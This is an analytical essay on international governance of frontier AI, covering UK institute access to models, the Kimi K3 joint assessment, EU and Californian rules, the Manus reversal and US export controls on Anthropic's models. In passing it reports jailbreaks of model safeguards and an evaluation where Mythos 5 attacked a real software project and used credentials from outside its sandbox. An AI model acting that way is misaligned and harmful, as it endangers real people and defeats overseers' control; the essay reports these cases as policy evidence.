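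The British institute has no legal right to this access. Developers give it models under voluntary agreements, and Computer Weekly noted reports from 2024 that it could not get some models despite promises made at the Bletchley Park summit the year before. The British government does not give "a running commentary" on which models the institute tests, as a minister put it in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so outsiders can't easily tell how complete its access is.

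In January 2025 the UK government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but only to strengthen its voluntary role, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In 2026 a Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses, according to the Society's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

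The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warned that turning the UK's AI testing institute into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The worry is reasonable, because engineers may speak less freely to someone who can fine them. To address it, the committee proposed a separate regulator that could demand independent checks and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. That regulator would still need leverage over Anthropic, most obviously the threat of losing the British market.

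A developer that volunteers a model gets expert testing in return. Let *U* be the value of that testing, *T* the developer's own cost of cooperating, including the risk of a leak, and *H* the expected cost of displeasing its home government. The developer cooperates if

*U* > *T* + *H*

The institute can raise *U* by testing well. Its testers got around the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and told the company how they did it. But Britain has little control over *H*. In an invented example, the testing is worth $10 million to a developer and cooperation costs it $3 million. If the developer also sees a 2 percent chance that cooperating will lose it $500 million of business at home, *H* is $10 million. The total cost of $13 million exceeds the benefit, so the developer keeps the model from the British.

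*H* appears to have risen in September 2026. Anthropic left the British institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. OpenAI had already let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

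In the same month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to protect critical infrastructure, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. The two policies can coexist, but they fit Keohane and Nye's description of a government whose parts deal with the same foreign country in different ways.

Access had recovered by 12 October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited weeks of work with the US government and the developers, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The institute also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release.

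The relationship had become less transgovernmental by Keohane and Nye's definition, because it now depended on the White House as well as on testers and companies. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan acknowledged the weakness, saying a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

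British practice may have had some influence in Washington before this. In 2026 the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that partly resembled the institute's approach. If Britain's example encouraged those rules, it helped build support for the kind of American review that later delayed British testing.

### What happened to the results

The institute's findings can reach people able to act on them, but those people are usually the developer or potential victims of an attack. In a House of Lords debate in June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including one that could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic released the model regardless. The minister did not address that point, but said the government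 had advised British companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

British officials acted similarly in December, after the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

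Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. This advice was useful and required no power over OpenAI, but it did not limit what OpenAI could release.

One of the institute's tests that went wrong gives some evidence of influence on a developer. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a British evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

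Anthropic's later models did better in a related test, in which the company counted how often they used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment. The rate fell from 39 percent for Mythos 5 to 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The British researchers' report can explain at most part of the fall, because it was published in October, after the first of those improvements, and Anthropic also had its own incidents to learn from.

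### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

A British minister told Parliament in February 2025 that the British institute would test models wherever they came from and share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). It did both with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability (CAISI, 2026).

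Besides the 41 exploit-writing tasks, the testers gave Kimi K3 initial access to a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and told it to attack. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the previous best open-weight model and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

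The network had no active defenders and included a deliberate route for attackers, so the result shows what the model could do to a small, badly protected company. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers called the findings preliminary because the model's hosting limited what they could run. Britain's AI Security Institute had said in an earlier post that it planned to do its usual tests once the weights were public.

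The results were public four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, but neither government had a legal way to stop the release. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. Network defenders in other countries were best placed to use the assessment, from which they learned roughly what attackers would soon be able to run on their own hardware.

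The joint assessment also had readers in Washington, where the administration was debating what to do about Kimi K3. But it did not examine distillation, the subject of senior officials' complaint that week. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, they complained that Chinese companies had distilled American models, which the treasury secretary called "stealing".

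CAISI had assessed an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in 2025. The new report carried a second government's name, which probably made it harder to dismiss as American commercial rivalry. The new interdependence approach implies that an ally inside China would help more, such as a Chinese regulator that could use the findings to argue for stronger safeguards in the next model, but the two agencies had no such partner.

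### One company under European and Californian rules

European officials have more obvious potential allies in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Regulatory Interdependence in Artificial Intelligence*, written before the AI Act passed, predicted that a jurisdiction acting alone would struggle to verify how developers had built their models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, now requires some of the same developers to document or report much of the information the EU wants.

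| Subject | EU Act and code of practice | SB 53, as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety framework | Signers of the code give it to the AI Office | The developer publishes it |
| First incident report | Within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
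| Risks from models used only inside the company | Disputed | Regular summaries of risk assessments go to the state's emergency office |
| Largest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

Some of this information is public, so regulators can get it without asking each other. Officials in Brussels can compare a developer's published Californian framework with what the company has told them in private. If the two differ, the Commission can ask why and fine the company for a misleading answer. California can also penalise a company for breaking its own published framework, so a promise first made to satisfy the EU could become enforceable in California if the developer includes it in the framework.

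SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. The testing network's methods could therefore enter Californian law if a developer promised to follow them. This is probably the most promising route to cross-national layering in AI, although it depends on a developer choosing to make a specific promise.

The most useful information is harder to share. California's emergency office receives summaries about models that companies use only internally, an area where the Commission's authority is weakest. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign regulators. The AI Act does let the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if both sides have agreed on how to protect it.

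The laws also overlap less than they appear to in the table. Most incidents reportable under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm, so OpenAI's July incident, in which agents reached Hugging Face's systems but nobody was hurt, may not have qualified. California might therefore have no reports of such cases to give European officials, even if it were free to share everything it received.

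### Private evaluators

Private evaluators can provide some of what officials can't get from each other. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, as did the British institute and the company Frontier Design. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

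OpenAI announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess it from inside the company, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Because OpenAI grants their access, they have some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor that the company pays.

METR has still published findings that are awkward for its hosts. It estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as three. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi used this estimate to argue that Anthropic was wrong to conclude that Mythos 5.2 had not reached one of its thresholds for AI-driven research. The estimate concerned a more advanced model that Anthropic was using internally.

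METR, a private evaluator, made information about an unreleased model available to any government. The European Commission could cite such findings when asking a developer how it assessed the risks. There is little public evidence that foreign governments have yet based a formal demand on a private evaluator's findings.

These evaluators also have an advantage over the British institute because most of the leading ones are American. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, it gave access to similar American organisations, according to the Financial Times. A government shut out by Washington might therefore learn more from an American non-profit's published report than from its own testers, though the government would have to accept the non-profit's choice of questions and the developer's redactions.

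### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

France tried to make some of these ties more formal with the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). Britain took part in the meeting and the US treasury secretary attended, but neither country was listed as a signatory.

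The signatories promised a common framework for testing models, building on the international network's work. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a shared collection and to improve early warnings of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to make it easier for qualified outsiders to evaluate their models. The French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews noted in *International security of the AI* (2026), so a developer that withheld a model would mainly risk embarrassment.

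Burnham wants a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That expertise could be more useful than the compact's principles to a government with no testers of its own, provided developers let the institute share what it learns from their models.

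The compact would need support from both Washington and Beijing. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in September, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Britain is therefore likely to avoid any major move when it takes over the presidency in December and to start with private talks, according to a Politico report summarised in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. A person familiar with the discussions described the plan as close to a coalition of the willing, which could go ahead without the home states of the developers it is meant to influence.

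## Control over founders, investors and place of incorporation

A company that moves its headquarters to escape its home state's authority may only partly succeed, because that state may still have power over the company's founders, over investors who do business there, and over technology and data that originated there.

Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, is the best test so far of such control. It began in Beijing, moved to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to the American company Meta that December. Four months later China ordered the completed sale undone, and by September 2026 Manus was independent again. Manus is not a frontier developer, since its agent runs on Western models. However, a frontier developer that moved abroad would face the same claims, with more technology at stake.

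### From Beijing to Meta

Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao founded the company in 2022 as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology. Its backers included the Chinese internet company Tencent and the investment firm HSG (HongShan), according to Fintech News Singapore (2026). In spring 2025, soon after Manus launched, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at $500 million.

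The first objections came from the United States. Treasury rules in force since January 2025 bar Americans from making some investments in Chinese AI companies and require them to report others. In May 2025, Semafor reported that the Treasury was asking whether Benchmark's investment fell under the rules. Senator John Cornyn objected that the Chinese Communist Party could use the technology to challenge the United States "economically and militarily" (Fortune, 2025).

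In July Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off dozens of people and moved its operations to Singapore. It did not ask Chinese regulators for approval, according to *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The move avoided American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) describes a complete restructuring that replaced the original Chinese company with a new holding structure in the Cayman Islands and Singapore.

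Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December for about $2 billion, four times Benchmark's valuation. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to the Associated Press report in OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Those promises probably reassured American critics but were unlikely to reassure officials in Beijing who worried about losing AI companies.

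On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, as Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reported. In March officials summoned Xiao and Ji to Beijing and later barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters' sources. The Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of an exit ban. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it.

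### How the sale was reversed

By then Meta had paid the investors, moved about 100 Manus employees into its Singapore offices and connected the product to its advertising systems. Beijing gave Meta several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. It was unclear which of Manus's assets counted as Chinese after the company had left China.

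From the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems. It also told its own employees to move their Manus projects elsewhere, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Straits Times).

In August former investors including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part. Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder.

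Manus then gave some users 12 days to back up the data they had generated since Meta bought the company, before deleting it. They could restore the backups afterwards. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in unnamed "specific jurisdictions". Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reported that Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September with its three founders in charge.

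The Financial Times reported in August that Beijing planned to lift the exit bans once the sale was undone, and that Xiao had told staff he expected to return to Singapore soon. According to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, which summarised that report, Tencent would hold only a minority stake and Manus would keep operating from Singapore.

China removed Manus's American owner and American lead investor, but it did not bring the company back to China. It also could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned in five months of working with the Manus team.

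### Which of China's tools had force

The investment review produced the formal order. Under measures in force since 2021, foreign investors must submit certain investments for security review before making them. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* lists penalties including orders to restore the original state and an entry in China's national credit records. The Manus decision was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under these measures, according to the International Bar Association's *The Meta-Manus deal*.

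China could not enforce the order in Singapore by itself, but it did not need Singapore's consent while the people under pressure were in Beijing. In *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach*, Singapore's trade minister, Gan (2026), told a member of parliament that states may regulate conduct abroad but cannot enforce their laws in Singapore without its consent. He did not mention Manus, but a month earlier Singapore had said that the affair broke no local law and that the government respected other countries' security concerns.

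China probably had a weaker case under its technology-export rules. Its list of controlled technologies has included some algorithms since 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok. But the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering adding AI agents, which suggests the existing list did not clearly cover them. It is also debatable whether a company exports technology when its engineers move abroad with what they know. The commerce ministry raised export law in January, but the April order came from the investment-review office.

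The exit bans applied the most immediate pressure. Huntington's argument about access to territory concerns organisations seeking entry, but Xiao and Ji needed to leave China. They were two of the people Meta had paid for, and China could hold them without help from a foreign court. The company kept operating because staff in Singapore carried on with their projects, but the bans gave the founders a strong personal reason to want a settlement, whatever Meta preferred.

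An exit ban works only on people who are in the country or come when summoned. Other founders who have moved to Singapore now know what may happen if they answer a summons, though some will still go because they have family or property in China.

China also had authority over the investors. Tencent does most of its business there and could hardly ignore the NDRC. Within days of the order, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund were planning to cooperate. Without them, Meta might have struggled to find a buyer that would pay $2 billion and that Beijing would accept.

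China blocks Meta's consumer apps, but Meta still received about $18 billion in revenue from China in 2024, or 11 percent of its total, according to its annual report. This came mainly from Chinese companies advertising to customers abroad. Fintech News Singapore calls Meta's commercial presence in the country minimal, which is true of its products but not its revenue. If half of that revenue was profit, a 10 percent chance of losing that business for a year would be an expected loss of $900 million. Beijing is not known to have threatened this revenue, but Meta must have been aware of the risk.

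Meta also lost little money by complying, because the buyback returned roughly what it had paid for Manus. It did lose the team and several months of work. Meta might have resisted longer if Beijing had demanded that it give up Manus for nothing.

The United States had less success with a similar order. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based app it had bought in 2017 and merged into TikTok. The American claim rested on the app's business and users in the United States. ByteDance sued and kept control of TikTok's American business until January 2026, after a 2024 law had threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines. Manus's owners were much less able to delay, because Chinese law makes security-review decisions final and two of the founders could not leave China.

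### What China left unexplained

Meta said the sale "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". The NDRC's public statement was one line long, gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, inferred that officials were concerned about critical technology and data going to a foreign company.

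On paper, an American company bought a Singaporean one, so the sale does not obviously count as foreign investment in China under Chinese law. An analysis published by Chambers links the sale to China because the project's research began there with a team from China. CTILS treats the move and the sale together as a transfer of Chinese AI assets abroad that ended with Meta owning them.

The argument is incomplete because officials never identified what technology, if any, was still in China at the end of 2025. If some of it was, the investment rules applied more easily. If it had all left, the more natural complaint was that Manus had exported it without permission, and Meta had then bought a foreign company. A decision that gave reasons would have had to address this. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* suggests that China kept the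 statement short to avoid a public precedent that someone could challenge in international arbitration.

The silence makes it hard for other companies to know whether they are safe. Carl Li, a partner at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, thought regulators might consider where the technology originated, where core research takes place, the founders' nationality and location, past operations in China, data flows, and how the company moved offshore. Almost any startup with a Chinese founder has at least one of these links, and nobody outside the government knows how many are enough for regulators to act.

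China has since adopted a regulation on outbound investment that would fit the next case better. In force since 1 July 2026, it applies to individuals resident in China as well as companies. It also bans transferring controlled technology indirectly without permission, such as by relocating technical staff, according to Mondaq's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026). XBMA's *China's New Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) calls it China's clearest legal basis yet for unwinding overseas deals, which implies that the basis in April was less clear.

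In October the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the export-control list. Until the revised list takes effect, Chinese companies must register before a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of one of them. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), this "effectively codifies the Manus case". The law firm Akin noted on 20 November, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), that the scope of both the controls and the registration duty remained unsettled. It is therefore too early to say whether a general-purpose agent like Manus would need a licence.

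### American capital in Chinese developers

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other regulators had told several private technology companies, including the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun, to reject American investment unless the government approved it. ByteDance had received similar instructions about existing shareholders selling shares to Americans, according to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*.

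The NDRC denied in May that it had ever required Chinese technology companies to refuse foreign investment, as reported in The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment, NDRC says*. The denial could be literally true even if companies must get permission before accepting American money, since a permission requirement is not an order to refuse all of it.

The United States also restricts these investments. As issued in 2024, its rules prohibit Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and require them to report an investment if the model used more than 10^23. Epoch AI's estimates, cited by ChinaTalk, put the largest Chinese models at about 2 × 10^25 operations in October 2026. The ban therefore applies to the Chinese developers with the largest models, whether or not Beijing approves of their investors.

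The American rules apply to the investor and have published thresholds, so a venture fund can work out for itself how they apply in most cases. The reported Chinese guidance instead applied to the company receiving the money, and a founder would have had to ask an official what it meant.

When both governments restrict the same investment, neither can bargain with it very well. Washington could offer Moonshot American capital in return for safety testing, but Moonshot would need Beijing's approval to accept. Restrictions have also spread to Chinese investment in American companies. In June, some American AI companies going public, including SpaceX, were shutting out Chinese investors, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026).

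### Moving abroad after Manus

A Chinese company that wants an American buyer has to persuade the US government that it is no longer Chinese. It can replace its Chinese owners, close its offices in China and move its engineers, but the Chinese government may treat each of these steps as a transfer of technology. The law firm Morgan Lewis sees less and less room for a structure that complies with both countries' rules. American chip controls also depend on who owns the buyer, so a Chinese developer's subsidiary could not get the best Nvidia chips just by having a Singapore address.

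Ben Chester Cheong, a lecturer at the Singapore University of Social Sciences, told Reuters that the Manus decision would not stop Chinese companies from moving to Singapore. He thinks they may have to show that they have really moved their management, research, intellectual property and data. Even that may not be enough for technology first developed in China, since Manus had already moved its headquarters and most of its team. It is safer for founders to leave China before they start developing their technology.

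China could lose startups by vetoing their sale to foreign buyers, as an invented example shows. A founder expects to sell a startup for $2 billion to an American buyer or $1 billion to a Chinese one. Starting in Singapore would remove the risk of a Chinese veto but cost $300 million more over the company's life, because engineers are more expensive there. If the founder puts the chance of a veto at 10 percent, starting in China is worth 0.9 × $2 billion + 0.1 × $1 billion, or $1.9 billion. Starting in Singapore is worth $1.7 billion, so the founder chooses China. If the Manus case raises the founder's estimate to 70 percent, starting in China is worth only $1.3 billion, and the founder chooses Singapore.

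China would then lose the company's early research and jobs, along with most of its authority over the company. Founders who expect foreign customers and foreign buyers for their companies are the most likely to leave, while those who plan to sell mainly to Chinese businesses have little reason to go.

Investors in Chinese AI companies warned that such interventions could deter foreign backers. Benchmark seems to have kept its profit, because Meta had already paid it and the firm took no part in the buyback. Future investors can't count on being paid before an intervention, and will probably want a lower price or a company with fewer links to China.

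Beijing has taken some steps to limit the damage. The NDRC's denial in May was partly an attempt to calm investors, and regulators reportedly assured Manus that its business could continue once the sale was undone. Chinese money can also replace some American money, as when Tencent took Benchmark's place. At the same time, China's securities regulator is pushing companies to list in Hong Kong directly instead of through offshore holding companies, according to the law firm Withers. A founder who lists directly will have no offshore parent company to sell to a foreign buyer.

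## How the home government decides who abroad may use a model

China had to pressure founders and investors because Manus had already left the country. The leading American developers are still in the United States and run their best models on servers they control, so Washington can tell them which foreigners may log in. It did this to Anthropic for 18 days in June 2026.

Many writers on technology companies would have expected the company to make that decision, with governments having to ask for access.

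### Companies as sovereigns

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs, that the biggest technology companies now resemble states. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* quotes his claim that they "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. One of Bremmer's examples was Facebook and Twitter's suspension of a sitting American president in January 2021, which no court or official had ordered. He expected companies to use this power in different ways. Some want open markets everywhere, some align themselves with their home government, and a few have founders who hope to make governments less important.

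Segal thinks AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Governments also depend on these companies for knowledge. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times what the US government spent on non-defence AI research the following fiscal year.

In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) calls the leading companies "digital warlords". Their influence comes from controlling something everyone else needs to build or use AI, whereas ordinary multinationals get theirs from jobs, production and lobbying. Nvidia, for example, supplies 92 percent of the graphics processors in data centres, and its CUDA software has become a standard without any government's approval. Like historical warlords, these companies do best where public institutions are weak, and states can contain or recruit them but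 never fully control them.

Governments respond by forming selective alliances of states and companies, which Weymouth calls techno-blocs. The United Arab Emirates, for example, got access to leading Nvidia chips by adopting American security standards and offering money and cheap energy.

Weymouth's argument works better for host states than for home states. Germany can't tell OpenAI whom to serve in Japan. But the United States used chip controls to restrict whom Nvidia could sell to. Weymouth discusses these controls too, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the companies Weymouth calls "warlords" operate outside domestic regulation.

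### Triangular diplomacy

An older theory gives companies a large role without making them sovereign. In *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), the business scholar John Stopford and the political economist Susan Strange argued that states had come to compete less for territory and more for the industries that create wealth, which forced states to bargain with foreign companies. They described a "triangular diplomacy" in which states negotiated with states, companies with companies, and states with companies, and illustrated it with cases from Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia.

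A bargain on one side of the triangle can change the bargains on the other two. Two companies may ally because a government has closed a market to one of them, or a trade minister may raise one company's problem in talks on an unrelated subject.

If Bremmer and Weymouth are right about AI, a foreign government that wants to use a restricted model would have to persuade the developer, whose decision would be final. Stopford and Strange's theory implies that the foreign government will also lobby the home government and look for a rival developer.

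### Who got Mythos by 2 June

Anthropic's Mythos is a good test case because many governments wanted access that few organisations had. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders. About 50 organisations, mostly American, got access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

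Anthropic had decided which banks and software makers could check their systems with the best available tool. But in late April the White House told the company that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Its concerns were security and the supply of computing power. The reported objection was not a legal order, yet Anthropic did not announce its expansion until 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others.

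Japan's government asked for access, and the subject seems to have come up in US diplomacy. Semafor reported that three Japanese banks got access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests that the meeting led to the access but doesn't prove it. A Treasury secretary would also be a natural person to ask about access for banks.

The EU negotiated directly with Anthropic, which denied EU regulators access in the spring. OpenAI then offered the EU its own latest model, and France's Mistral was reportedly discussing a similar product with European banks. Anthropic made the EU an offer in early June after weeks of talks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Competition between developers may have helped the EU, as it would in Stopford and Strange's account.

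On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Each still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Japan's finance minister said the government and several financial institutions were among them and that Japan was "very grateful", according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

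Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*, citing the Financial Times, lists Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, India and eight European countries. The organisations included Samsung, NATO and the payment-messaging system SWIFT. Most of the countries are American allies, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

The EU body on the list was ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not enforce the AI Act. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

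A foreign applicant in this position needs two approvals. Let *y* be the chance that the developer agrees and *w* the chance that its home government then allows it. The chance of getting the model is

*y* × *w*

Suppose the developer's willingness, *y*, is 0.8 and Washington's, *w*, is 0.3, which gives the applicant a 24 percent chance. Raising the developer's willingness by 0.2 brings the chance to 30 percent, while raising Washington's by 0.2 brings it to 40 percent. An applicant that can do only one would gain more by lobbying Washington. In practice, a developer is also more willing to say yes when it knows its government approves.

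### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small number of Glasswing partners. The company received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June.

The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Foreign persons are, broadly, people who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents, and organisations not incorporated in the United States. The requirement covered both a Canadian customer in Toronto and an Indian engineer on Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone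 within hours.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to its models. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the researchers had got round some of Fable 5's safeguards, a technique known as jailbreaking, and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. This is a very good example of triangular diplomacy, because dealings between two companies became a dispute between one of them and a state.

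The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws.

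According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company later tested could produce the one piece of attack code in the Amazon report, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep that capability from anyone. Anthropic had the most to gain from this result, but the US government's testers at CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. Officials may also have worried that the technique could unlock other capabilities, which a test of one piece of code can't rule out.

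The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June a second letter lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Chatham House, all the listed organisations were American. A French engineer could therefore use the model at a listed company but not at a French bank. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls altogether.

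| Date in 2026 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations, mostly American | Not released | Not released |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, subject to security checks | Not released | Not released |
| 9 June | No change | A few Glasswing partners | Public |
| 12 June | Not named in the order | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
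| 26 June | Not named in the order | Listed American organisations | Off for everyone |
| 1 July | Not named in the order | American organisations, with foreign partners waiting | Public worldwide |

The order did not mention Mythos Preview, the version that foreign organisations had been promised ten days earlier, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early users kept the preview. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* names two companies that confirmed they had kept it, Cisco and the security company Dragos, both of which are American.

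What happened to foreign users of the preview is less certain. The order did not bar them, but Chatham House wrote that the EU lost its access to Mythos within days of the offer. Both could be true if the offer covered Mythos 5, or if European bodies had not finished the security checks and Anthropic paused new admissions. Most likely, foreign organisations already using the preview could continue, but those still waiting had no guarantee of access.

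### The legal grounds and the objections

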